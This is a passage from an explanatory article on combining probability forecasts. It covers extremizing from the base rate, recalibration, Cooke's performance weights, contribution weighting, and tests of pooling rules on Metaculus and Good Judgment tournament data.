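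The guarantee also covers only plain averages, and adjusting a plain average of near-certain forecasts can produce an impossible probability. If five experts average 1% and the base rate is 20%, multiplying the 19-point distance between them by 1.53 gives a probability of −9%. Working in log odds avoids this, but the theorem doesn't cover that use. According to the blog post, the logit model gives nearly the same factor if $\lambda$ is about 0.58, though nothing in the model requires that value.

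### Measuring from the base rate

The earlier derivation moves the pooled forecast away from the base rate, whereas many extremizing rules move it away from 50%. Each forecast already includes the base rate, so adding up $n$ forecasts in log odds counts it $n$ times, and we subtract the base rate's log odds $n-1$ times to correct for this.

Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, give an example with a base rate of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Two experts with separate evidence each say 89%, or 8 to 1, so each has found evidence that doubles the odds. The correct pooled odds are 16 to 1, or 94.1%, which is more extreme than either expert's forecast. Multiplying the experts' odds together gives 64 to 1, or 98.5%, which is too high because it counts the base rate twice.

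When the base rate is far from 50%, the choice of reference point can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the pooled forecast. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* uses the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% there means rain is much more likely than usual. If several forecasters say 40%, extremizing by a factor of 1.5 lowers the pooled forecast to 35% when measured from 50%, but raises it to 62% when measured from 10%.

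Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, also measure extremeness from the overall average of the quantity being forecast. For a yes-or-no event, that average is the base rate, which is often far from 50%. In the *Bayesian Ensembles* data, 8.5% of a lender's home loans defaulted and about 12% of a dealer's used cars were defective.

For one-off political events it may be hard to say what the base rate is, and a mistake does more damage when the factor is large. Rearranging the extremizing formula gives

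$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=d\,\bar\ell-(d-1)\,\ell_0.$$

If we overestimate the base-rate odds by a factor of two, the pooled odds will be too low by a factor of 1.4 when $d$ is 1.5, and by a factor of 16 when $d$ is 5. The relevant base rate is the one the experts started from, so it helps to ask them what it was.

### When to make the forecast less extreme

Anti-extremizing is the opposite of extremizing. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* defines it to include moving a pooled forecast closer to the base rate or past it to the other side, and shows that shared evidence can make this the right choice.

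Suppose two experts forecast whether a borrower will default, and they initially consider every default rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Each has seen the records of two similar borrowers. After seeing $k$ defaults among $m$ borrowers, an expert should forecast $(k+1)/(m+2)$. One expert saw two defaults and forecasts 75%, while the other saw one and forecasts 50%. Their forecasts average 62.5%.

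| What the experts saw | Defaults among distinct borrowers | Right forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Four different borrowers | 3 of 4 | 66.7% |
| Three borrowers, one of whom both experts saw | 2 of 3 | 60% |

If one borrower appears in both sets of records, that borrower must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. The average counts this default twice, so the right answer is closer to the starting point of 50%.

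Overlap like this is common. Experts in the same field often have similar training and use similar models, and computer models trained on the same data tend to pick up the same patterns. If the experts are also overconfident, a factor below 1 may be best. Suppose five people read the same news report and all say 1%, but events to which they all give 1% happen 5% of the time. The pooled forecast should then be 5%, which means multiplying the log odds by 0.64.

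Anti-extremizing can be right even when the experts have separate evidence, particularly when one forecast is near-certain. Suppose the base rate is 10%, one expert says 50%, and another says 0.1%. Their linear pool is 25%, which is above the base rate. But the first expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 9 and the second's divides them by 111, so together they imply 0.9%. Extremizing the linear pool away from the base rate would therefore raise the forecast when it should be lowered.

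### If nobody knows the base rate

For the two analysts who both said 25%, the right pooled forecast was 10% if they started from 50% and 50% if they started from 10%. Chen and colleagues looked for the safest rule when the person combining two forecasts doesn't know where the experts started. They assumed that a hidden condition, such as whether a patient is in a high-risk or low-risk group, determines the chance of the event. The two experts have separate evidence about the condition, and the person combining their forecasts doesn't know how risky or how common each group is.

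Their rule multiplies each expert's log odds by 0.585 and adds the results. For the two analysts, this is the same as multiplying the log-odds pool by 1.17, which moves the forecast further from 50% and gives 21.7%. A factor of 2 would be right if the base rate were 50% and the evidence bore directly on the outcome. Otherwise it could be badly wrong, so the safest choice is a forecast only slightly more extreme than the average.

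They measured each rule by its average squared distance from the forecast of someone who knows everything about the situation. In the worst case, this average is 0.0255 for their rule and 0.0625 for the linear pool. The square roots give typical errors of 16 and 25 percentage points. No rule can guarantee an average below 0.0234, so theirs is close to the best possible.

The guarantee depends heavily on the experts' evidence being separate. If it can overlap or interact in any way, Chen and colleagues show that no rule has a better guarantee than ignoring both experts and always forecasting 50%. Their measure is also insensitive to differences between very small probabilities. For forecasts of 10% and 0.1%, their rule gives 0.5% and the log-odds pool gives 1.0%, a squared difference of only about 0.00003.

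### How one near-certain forecast changes the result

With five experts, Neyman and Roughgarden's formula gives a factor close to 1.5. The table multiplies the log odds of the forecasts of 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 0.1% by 1.5.

| Pool | Not extremized | From 50% | From a base rate of 20% | From a base rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool, all five | 6.8% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Log-odds pool, without the 0.1% | 17.6% | 9.0% | 16.5% | 22.9% |
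| Linear pool or median, all five | 15.0% | 6.9% | 12.9% | 18.2% |

With a base rate of 10%, including the fifth expert's 0.1% forecast causes extremizing to lower the log-odds average instead of raising it. The other four forecasts average 17.6% in log odds, which is above the base rate, so extremizing raises the average to 22.9%. With the fifth expert included, the average is 6.8%, which is below the base rate, so extremizing lowers it to 5.6%. The linear pool and the median stay above the base rate even with the fifth expert, so extremizing raises both to 18.2%.

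Extremizing switches from raising the pooled forecast to lowering it when the fifth expert's forecast falls below about 0.8%. At 1%, the extremized log-odds pool would be 10.6%, slightly above the base rate. The direction may therefore depend on whether this expert says 1% or 0.5%.

A larger extremizing factor makes the fifth expert even more influential, because it increases the effect of every forecast on the log-odds pool. An expert who divides their odds by 10 divides the pooled odds by 1.6 without extremizing, by 2 with a factor of 1.5, and by 10 with a factor of 5. If the base rate is 10% and all the evidence is separate, the first four experts jointly imply a 60.5% chance, although none of them forecasts more than 30%. Adding the fifth expert reduces this to 1.4%.

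Extremizing near-certain forecasts is risky even when all the experts agree. If all five experts say 0.1%, extremizing by a factor of 1.5 lowers the forecast to about 1 in 32,000 measured from 50%, or 1 in 10,500 measured from a base rate of 10%. A forecast that low might make sense if each expert had found a different obstacle to the event. But if all five are relying on the same legal deadline, they have only one piece of evidence, and the pooled forecast should stay at 0.1% or rise a little to allow for the chance that they have all misread the law.

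## Can a track record show whose near-certainty to trust?

If the fifth expert has made many forecasts before, the planner can check how they turned out. The planner can then replace the expert's 0.1% with the rate at which events with such forecasts have happened, or leave the expert's numbers alone and give the expert more or less weight. A standing panel can also adjust everyone's weight each time a question resolves.

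Correcting an expert's forecasts has a different effect from giving them less weight. In the first section's example, Cleo sorted questions exactly as well as Ben but said 0.1% and 99.9% where he said 5% and 80%. Correcting her numbers would give her the same forecasts as Ben. A low weight would limit the harm from her overconfidence, but it would also make less use of her ability to sort questions.

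### Recalibration curves

The simplest form of recalibration is a lookup table. We group a person's past forecasts by stated probability and count how often the events happened. If the fifth expert's near-certain forecasts have failed 16% of the time, as the Good Judgment volunteers' certain forecasts did, the expert's 0.1% becomes 16%, and the log-odds pool rises from 6.8% to 17.3%. Without the fifth expert, the pool would be 17.6%, so the recalibrated forecast has almost no effect.

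Few people have made enough forecasts to fill in a whole table, so researchers usually fit a curve. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, describe a common one, which turns a stated probability $p$ into a corrected probability $\hat p$:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\gamma\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\tau$$

A slope $\gamma$ below 1 makes forecasts less extreme, and a slope above 1 makes them more extreme. The constant $\tau$ moves all the forecasts up or down.

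The curve leaves forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% unchanged, although these may need correcting most. It also applies one slope to the whole scale. If $\tau$ is zero, turning 0.1% into 16% takes a slope of 0.24, which also turns 10% into 37%. If someone is overconfident only when nearly certain, this would make their moderate forecasts worse, so their near-certain forecasts need a separate correction.

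A curve fitted to very few results mostly reflects noise. Han and Budescu illustrate their method with two economists' forecasts of inflation in 2001. The slope that would have given the best score was 0.62 for one economist and 3.91 for the other. Neither slope is a sound basis for adjusting that economist's next forecast.

### Correcting before or after pooling

Han and Budescu also summarize a 2014 study by Turner and colleagues, who used data from the IARPA tournament to compare correcting individual forecasts with correcting the pooled forecast. The best method corrected each forecast and then averaged the log odds. Allowing for differences between people improved the results only slightly.

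If everyone has the same curve and we average log odds, the order makes no difference:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\gamma\ell_i+\tau)=\gamma\bar\ell+\tau,$$

where $\ell_i$ is expert $i$'s log odds and $\bar\ell$ is the average. The order matters if we average probabilities, or if people need different corrections. In the five-expert panel, a correction after pooling has only the 6.8% to work with, and five people who all said 6.8% would have produced the same number. Correcting first lets us change only the forecast we distrust.

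The two corrections can also go in opposite directions, because an overconfident person's forecasts need a slope below 1, while a pool of forecasts from people with different evidence needs a slope above 1. Moderating the fifth expert's forecast and then extremizing the pool can therefore make sense.

### Correcting a crowd that has no track record

Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, correct a crowd's average without using past results. They ask each person for a forecast and a guess at the average of the others' forecasts, then use the guesses to estimate the base rate that everyone started from. Someone who knows only that base rate should forecast it and expect the others' average to equal it. So they fit a straight line to the guesses plotted against the forecasts, and their estimate is the point on the line where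 guess and forecast are equal.

Suppose that people who say 40% typically expect the crowd's forecasts to average 55%, and people who say 90% expect them to average 80%. On the line through these two points, a person's own forecast equals the average they expect at 70%, so 70% is the estimated base rate. If the crowd's actual average is 60%, tripling its distance from this base rate in log odds gives 38%, whereas tripling its distance from 50% gives 77%.

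Peker and Wilkening tested the method on 910 tasks about school science, state capitals, art prices and American football. The crowd's average was on the correct side of 50% in 626 tasks and on the correct side of the estimated base rate in 703. The gain came entirely from false statements, which people had tended to believe. For true statements the method did worse. The average was on the wrong side of the estimated base rate in 167 of 437 tasks, compared with 21 for 50%. Overall, the corrected forecasts were better calibrated than averages extremized from 50%.

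This method corrects the crowd's forecast, but it can't show whether one member's 0.1% forecast is reliable. It also needs many forecasters, because a line fitted to only five points would depend heavily on the fifth expert.

### Cooke's classical model

The classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the 1980s, weights experts by their performance on test questions. Analysts have used it to assess volcanic hazards, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe how it works:

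1. The experts answer test questions from their own field, often about ten, to which the analysts know or will soon learn the answers. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three values, which the truth should fall below with probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95%. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities $p_k$ of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
2. The analysts find the share $s_k$ of true answers that fell in each range. For $N$ questions, they calculate $T=2N\sum_k s_k\ln(s_k/p_k)$, which is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large through bad luck, using a standard approximation.
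3. An information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over all plausible values.
4. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight in a linear pool.
5. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The analysts choose the cutoff that gives the pool itself the best combined score on the test questions.

The table shows the calibration score for ten questions, with multiple misses split evenly between the two ends. For a calibrated expert, about one of the ten true answers should fall outside the range from the 5% value to the 95% value.

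| True answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.55 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.68 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.000005 |

The score falls so fast because it is the probability of getting such a result through bad luck, and each extra miss makes that much less likely. A longer test penalizes the same share of misses more harshly. An expert who misses 12 of 20 questions scores about 0.000001, lower than one who misses 6 of 10. A short test penalizes too much caution only slightly, because an expert with no misses still scores 0.55.

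Narrow ranges can't make up for this, because information scores vary much less. Suppose one expert has one miss and an information score of 1, and another has six misses and an information score of 2. The second expert gets only about 0.5% of the combined weight, even without a cutoff.

The model can therefore identify experts who are badly overconfident in general. But it tests only their 5%, 50% and 95% points, so it can't show whether events an expert rates at 0.1% happen 0.1% or 2% of the time. It also doesn't correct anyone's numbers, as Colson and Cooke emphasize. In 12 of the 33 studies they analysed, the most commonly used version of the weights gave all the weight to one expert. If that expert were nearly certain, the pooled forecast would be too.

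The calibration score also assumes that the test questions are unrelated. If several of them ask about the same indicator in different regions, one surprise can make a good expert miss them all. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated calibrated experts and found that up to 68% scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. For three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 related questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

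### Do performance weights work on new questions?

Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that this comparison favored Cooke's weights, because it used the same questions that had determined them and the same score that they are designed to maximize.

For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions, scored the pools on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the analysis to 49 studies in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), and performance weights won in 42. The performance-weighted pools had a lower average calibration score on the remaining questions, at 0.43 against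 0.54 for equal weights, but they won because they were more informative.

Other researchers tested performance weights by leaving out one question at a time and got weaker results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but not in a later analysis of 40.

Cooke objects that testing a pool on a left-out question is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80% chance, another always gives it 20%, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often. Both experts predict the tosses equally well, so they get equal weights and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. If we leave out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pool gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. If we leave out a head instead, the pool gives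 the missing head only a 32% chance. The bias is real, but it doesn't show how large the advantage of performance weights is.

The choice of score matters too, since the 42 wins still use the classical model's own measure. Cooke and colleagues also checked how far each pool's median was from the truth. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted pool's median, and 1.65 times as large as those of a performance-weighted pool's median. By this measure, most of the improvement came from pooling whole distributions, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

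An individual expert's weight can be very unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests support the method, not any particular set of weights.

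However, the differences between experts reflect skill as well as luck. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per study. If the experts were equally good, the real panels should have scored about the same as the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies.

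### How much worse is the crowd without a person?

Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, measure a person's contribution by comparing the crowd's score with and without them. Suppose nine people give an event a 20% chance and a tenth gives it 70%. If the event happens, adding the tenth person improves the Brier score of the average from 0.64 to 0.56. The measure rewards people who are right when the crowd is wrong, whereas proxy scores penalize them, but it can't be calculated until outcomes are known. Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose average contribution is negative and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

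They tested this on 104 current events, using the 420 members of a forecasting site who had answered at least ten questions. When they calculated the weights for forecasting an event, they left that event out. The table shows their results converted to ordinary Brier scores.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.163 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 0.135 |
| Contribution weights | 0.117 |
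| Weights from each person's own past scores | 0.227 |
| The same, using only the best past scorers | 0.199 |

Contribution weights reduced the error by 28%, and more than half of that reduction came from choosing whom to include. They beat equal weights on 71 of 90 later events.

Weighting people by their past scores did worse than equal weights. Budescu and Chen argue that these scores are weak evidence of skill, because nearly everyone does well on some events and badly on others. Members also chose which questions to answer, so some may have scored well only because they chose easy ones. Still, uninformative scores should produce nearly equal weights, and so a forecast that isn't much worse. The comparison with equal weights is therefore the more convincing result.

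An expert can make a positive contribution to a pool even if their own probabilities are inaccurate. Including the fifth expert lowers the linear pool from 18.8% to 15.0%, which improves its average Brier score if such events happen less than about 17% of the time. With the log-odds pool and the log score, the limit is about 11%. So if events the fifth expert puts at 0.1% happened 10% of the time, 100 times as often as forecast, including that expert would still improve both pools.

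### Learning weights as questions resolve

A panel that forecasts every week can start with equal weights and update them after each result. The usual goal is low regret, which is the difference between the panel's total score and the total it would have had with the best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight.

Learning from a track record how much weight to give each expert is especially hard for a log-odds pool under the log score. Suppose two experts have equal weight. One gives an event a chance of one in a billion, the other says 50%, and the event happens. The log-odds pool gave it a chance of about 1 in 32,000, for a loss of 10.4, compared with 0.7 for the second expert. Even if the second expert is perfect from then on and the panel copies that expert on every later question, it never makes up the difference. The pool's loss grows without limit as the first expert's forecast gets closer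 to zero. A linear pool would have said 25%, for a loss of only 1.4, and researchers have long known how to learn weights for linear pools, even under the log score.

Neyman and Roughgarden show in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* that weights for the experts can be learned from their track record if the experts are calibrated. Events to which a calibrated expert gives a one-in-a-billion chance happen about once in a billion times, so the large loss from a nearly certain forecast being wrong almost never occurs. Their algorithm sets the weights before seeing the forecasts, then moves them slightly in the direction that would have improved the last score. Over $T$ questions, its expected regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\ln T$, so the average regret per question approaches zero.

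The result holds even if the experts are imperfectly calibrated, as long as none of them understates the probability of an outcome by more than some fixed factor. If outcomes an expert gives a 0.1% chance happen 16% of the time, the expert understates their probability by a factor of 160. If outcomes given exactly 0% sometimes happen, no factor is large enough, so a panel that learns log-odds weights should cap or recalibrate such forecasts first.

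The guarantee also takes effect too slowly for a small panel that answers 20 questions a year to rely on it. Ignoring constants, which grow with the number of experts, the bound on average regret is 0.46 after 100 questions and 0.09 after 10,000. For comparison, always saying 50% has a loss of 0.69 per question.

### How many questions does it take?

Even the Good Judgment tournament had too few questions to test forecasts of 0.1%, and one person's record is usually shorter. The table shows how likely an expert is to have a perfect record after giving 0.1% to a number of unrelated events, depending on how often such events really happen.

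| Number of forecasts | True rate 0.1% | True rate 1% | True rate 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 74% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | almost zero |
| 300 | 74% | 5% | almost zero |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | almost zero |

Thirty forecasts are enough to identify most people whose near-certain forecasts are wrong 16% of the time. But 300 are barely enough to distinguish a true rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, and only if none of the events happens. If exactly one does, the record is only 1.5 times as likely under a rate of 0.1% as under 1%, so it is almost no evidence about which is right.

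The experts in Colson and Cooke's studies each answered only 7 to 17 test questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites an objection by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

### Borrowing from other people and other forecasts

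When one expert's record is short, we can combine it with other people's. Suppose near-certain forecasts by similar experts have failed 16% of the time. We can count that experience as 25 forecasts by the fifth expert, four of which failed, and then add the expert's own record. The number 25 is invented for this example. The right number is larger the more alike the experts are.

| Fifth expert's own record | Estimated failure rate | Log-odds pool |
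|---|---|---|
| No past forecasts | 16% | 17.3% |
| 10 near-certain forecasts, no failures | 11% | 16.2% |
| 100, no failures | 3.2% | 12.8% |
| 300, no failures | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| Taken at face value | 0.1% | 6.8% |

Even after 300 successes, the expert's forecast of 0.1% counts as 1.2%. That may be too harsh on an exceptional forecaster, but to justify a lower figure we would need a reason to think this expert differs from the others, such as knowledge of the legal deadline.

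In *Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates*, Lee and Danileiko (2014) estimate people's calibration and expertise together, without using any correct answers. They asked 145 people for 40 percentages, such as the share of the world's fresh water that is frozen, and another 145 people for 40 probabilities in football. Their model treats everyone's answers as distorted, noisy versions of the same unknown truths, and its estimates were more accurate than the mean or the median of the answers. But the model assumes that people overstate small probabilities, so it makes low forecasts lower, which would be the wrong direction for an expert who says 0.1% too readily.

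We can also use the same person's less extreme forecasts, which are usually more numerous. Suppose events to which the fifth expert gives 20% happen 25% of the time, and those given 5% happen 10% of the time. If we extend a straight line through these two points in log odds, events given 0.1% should happen 0.7% of the time. This assumes that the pattern continues for extreme forecasts, on which the Good Judgment volunteers did much worse than their other forecasts would suggest. Slips and misread questions alone could keep the true rate above 0.7%, however good the expert's judgment is elsewhere.

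### Why are equal weights hard to beat?

Weights estimated from past results often do no better than equal ones, even though it seems obvious that better forecasters should get more weight. This is partly because ideal weights improve accuracy only a little when experts are similar, and errors in estimating the weights can easily reduce accuracy by more than that.

Suppose two experts' log odds have independent random errors, with variances of 1 and 1.5. Weighting the experts equally gives a pooled error variance of 0.625. The ideal weights, 60% and 40%, reduce it by only 4%, to 0.6. If we give the better expert 70% instead, the variance is back to 0.625. Even if we could observe each error directly, we would need about 23 questions before we could expect estimated weights to beat equal ones. With yes-or-no questions, we see only whether the event happened, so we would need many more.

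When some experts are much worse than others, even rough estimates of the ideal weights beat equal weights. For example, if two experts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 9, the pooled forecast has an error variance of 2.5 with equal weights and 0.9 with the ideal weights.

Cooke's weights may do well with so few test questions because a short test can identify badly overconfident experts. About three quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies had calibration scores below 0.05. Related questions may account for some of these low scores, but the panels probably did include many badly overconfident people. Once they are excluded, the remaining experts may be too similar to rank with a dozen questions, so weighting them equally is reasonable.

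## Which pooling rules have scored best on real forecasts?

In most comparisons on human forecasts, an extremized average scores best, followed by the plain log-odds pool, the median and the linear pool. The gaps are usually small, and they shrink further when researchers extremize each kind of average by the amount that works best for it. The log-odds pool therefore seems to beat the linear pool mainly because its probabilities are more extreme.

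### Tests on geopolitical and trivia questions

The best-known comparison is the logit-model study by Satopää and colleagues, which used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The extremized log-odds pool had the best Brier score. Without extremizing, the log-odds pool still beat the linear pool and the median, but it did not beat some of the more complicated rules.

Critics object that the researchers chose the extremizing factor after they knew how the events had turned out. Satopää and colleagues argue that a rule with only one adjustable number is robust against overfitting, meaning that it can't be fitted closely to the quirks of one data set. Both points can be true, because a single number can't be tuned to each of 69 outcomes but can still reflect how underconfident this crowd was. Another crowd may need a different factor.

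Rules that need no past outcomes avoid the problem. In their separate paper on overlapping information, Satopää and colleagues compared several such rules on forecasts that 44 superforecasters made about 123 events, 23 of which happened. Between 17 and 34 of them forecast each event. The overlap model in the table uses the spread of the forecasts to estimate how much information the forecasters have and how much of it they have in common.

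| Rule | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.132 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Overlap model | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.049 |
| Always the base rate, 19% | 0.152 | 0 | 0 |

The log-odds pool beat the linear pool by 0.004, a lead that a few unexpected outcomes could have reversed. Suppose that the log-odds pool gave a 10% chance to each of three events that didn't happen, and the linear pool gave each 20%. If those three events had happened, the linear pool would have scored better overall.

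Seaver's *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (1978) found that the linear and log-odds pools performed about equally well when 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions. The individual probabilities all lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules usually give similar answers. For example, if four people say 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the linear pool is 75% and the log-odds pool is 77%.

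In a simulation of 100,000 panels of ten, the two pools typically differed by no more than 3 percentage points when most individual probabilities were between 10% and 90%. When they ranged from about 0.7% to 99.2%, the difference was often much larger, up to about 18 points. Seaver's experiment left out the extreme forecasts, where the pools differ most, so its result doesn't conflict with the later ones.

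### The Metaculus comparison

A larger test used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Half of them had at least 78 forecasters, and nine in ten had at least 34. The analyst scored each rule twice, once weighting everyone's latest forecast equally and once giving more weight to recently updated forecasts, as Metaculus does.

| Rule | Log score, recency weights | Log score, equal weights | Brier, recency weights | Brier, equal weights |
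|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 0.370 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.380 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Log-odds pool, extremized by 2.5 | 0.386 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.131 |
| Linear pool | 0.392 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.138 |

Recency weights improved the log score by 0.037 to 0.046, depending on the rule. Switching from the linear pool to the log-odds pool improved it by only 0.022 with recency weights and 0.029 without. A linear pool of recent forecasts beat a log-odds pool that gave old forecasts full weight. Someone with limited effort would do better to ask the experts for updated forecasts than to change the formula.

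Extremizing by 2.5 gave the log-odds pool a slightly better Brier score with recency weights, but a clearly worse log score. That factor turns a pooled forecast of 10% into 0.4%. If the event then happens, the Brier score rises only from 0.81 to 0.99, but the log score rises from 2.3 to 5.5.

The analyst also tried the geometric mean of the probabilities, without rescaling to make the chances of "yes" and "no" add up to 100%. With recency weights it had a log score of 0.368, slightly better than the log-odds pool. For forecasts of 10% and 50% it gives 22%, while the log-odds pool gives 25%. Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen, so a rule that gives lower probabilities had an advantage. It would probably lose this advantage on questions worded the other way round.

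### Smaller extremizing factors

After the factor of 2.5 did badly, Neyman suggested trying a smaller one. A second analyst found that a factor of 1.5 improved the forecasts on recent questions, then ran a fuller comparison on 899 questions, again with recency weights.

| Average | Extremizing | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | None | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Linear pool | By 1.60, fitted to these questions | 0.112 | 0.355 |
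| Log-odds pool | None | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Log-odds pool | By 1.55, fitted to these questions | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Log-odds pool | By Neyman and Roughgarden's formula, from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Log-odds pool | By the same formula, from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Without extremizing, the log-odds pool's log score was better than the linear pool's by 0.022. When each pool was extremized by its own best factor, the advantage was only 0.005. The LessWrong post in favor of averaging probabilities had predicted that the advantage would disappear altogether, which was nearly right. Powell and colleagues' results on the Good Judgment events follow the same pattern, with an extremized linear pool scoring 0.061 and a plain log-odds pool 0.063.

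Neyman and Roughgarden's formula did as well as the fitted factor, although it uses no outcomes. It gives a factor of about 1.7 for crowds of this size. Its performance is better evidence for moderate extremizing than a fitted factor's, even though they derived the formula for plain averages and a different measure of error.

The best score in the table came from extremizing from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes". Nobody could have known that share exactly beforehand, although it seems to have been fairly stable over time. It is also unclear why this helped, because it makes the pooled odds of "yes" about 1.5 times higher on every question than extremizing from 50% does, even though these users already tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". I would want to see the result hold on new questions before relying on it.

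### Will an underconfident crowd stay underconfident?

The first analyst objected to basing any advice on the fitted factors. Unless a crowd is perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve its past forecasts, so finding one proves little. By Metaculus's own measure, its users were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident afterwards. A factor fitted to the whole period would therefore make current forecasts too extreme. The analyst added that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters can see one another's numbers, because their forecasts then draw on more of the same information.

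The second analyst replied that a crowd's confidence probably changes slowly, so the last 100 questions should be a fair guide to the next 100. They thought a factor chosen this way had about a 70% chance of beating no extremizing.

The first analyst tested the idea by repeatedly choosing the factor that would have worked best on the previous 100 questions and applying it to later ones. Over the most recent 200 or so questions, the extremized pool scored only marginally better than the plain log-odds pool and the median. This supports the skeptic on the practical question. Once a crowd is well calibrated, a factor learned from its recent record will be close to 1 and will barely change the pooled forecast.

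A stronger criticism is that extremizing succeeded in the IARPA tournament by luck. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* attributes this claim in a footnote to one expert, who said newer data suggested it. Others have repeated the claim, but the footnote cites no data. When a reader asked for the source, the answer was that a researcher had mentioned it in conversation.

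The reason given in the footnote is that extremizing should usually bring small gains but occasionally large losses. Suppose a crowd's 90% forecasts are perfectly calibrated and someone extremizes them to 95%. The Brier score improves by 0.0075 when the event happens and worsens by 0.0925 when it doesn't, for an average loss of 0.0025 per question. Over 100 such questions, there is about a 21% chance that seven or fewer of the events fail to happen, in which case extremizing will still look helpful.

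One good season proves little, but over the 346 questions resolved in the tournament's first three seasons, the chance of being fooled in this example falls to about 5%. The Good Judgment team also refitted its factors before each season, using data from all earlier seasons. The best factors were still well above 1 before the fourth season, which is evidence against a lucky first year explaining everything.

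### Polls, markets and better forecasters

Those factors come from *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), which compared pooled forecasts with prediction markets on the 136 questions of the tournament's fourth season. In these markets, people used play money to trade contracts that paid out if an event happened, and the price served as the pooled probability.

An earlier study led by Atanasov, published in 2017, compared ordinary volunteers' pooled forecasts with a market in which volunteers traded with one another. According to the 2024 paper, pooled forecasts from teams were more accurate than the market months before a question closed, and about equally accurate in the last few weeks. The 2024 study instead used a market with an automated trader that always offers a price, and it added separate groups of superforecasters. The Brier scores in the table are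 on the tournament's doubled scale.

| Group | Market, Brier | Pooled forecasts, Brier | Market, log | Pooled forecasts, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 0.215 | 0.203 | 0.350 | 0.328 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 | 0.300 | 0.270 |

The pooled forecasts did slightly better than the markets, but the difference could be luck. Superforecasters clearly outperformed ordinary volunteers under both systems, even though the volunteer groups were three times as large.

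Atanasov and colleagues tested a pooling rule that used only recent forecasts, gave the most accurate people 13 to 16 times the weight of a typical one, and extremized the result by a factor of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. They ran it once with averaged probabilities and once with averaged log odds. For superforecasters the two versions practically tied, with Brier scores of 0.156 and 0.157. This is the fairest test of the two averages, because the researchers had set the factors and weights for both from earlier seasons.

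Choosing better forecasters improved accuracy more than refining the formula. A linear pool of superforecasters' forecasts, without weights or extremizing, had a Brier score 15% lower than the full rule applied to ordinary volunteers' forecasts.

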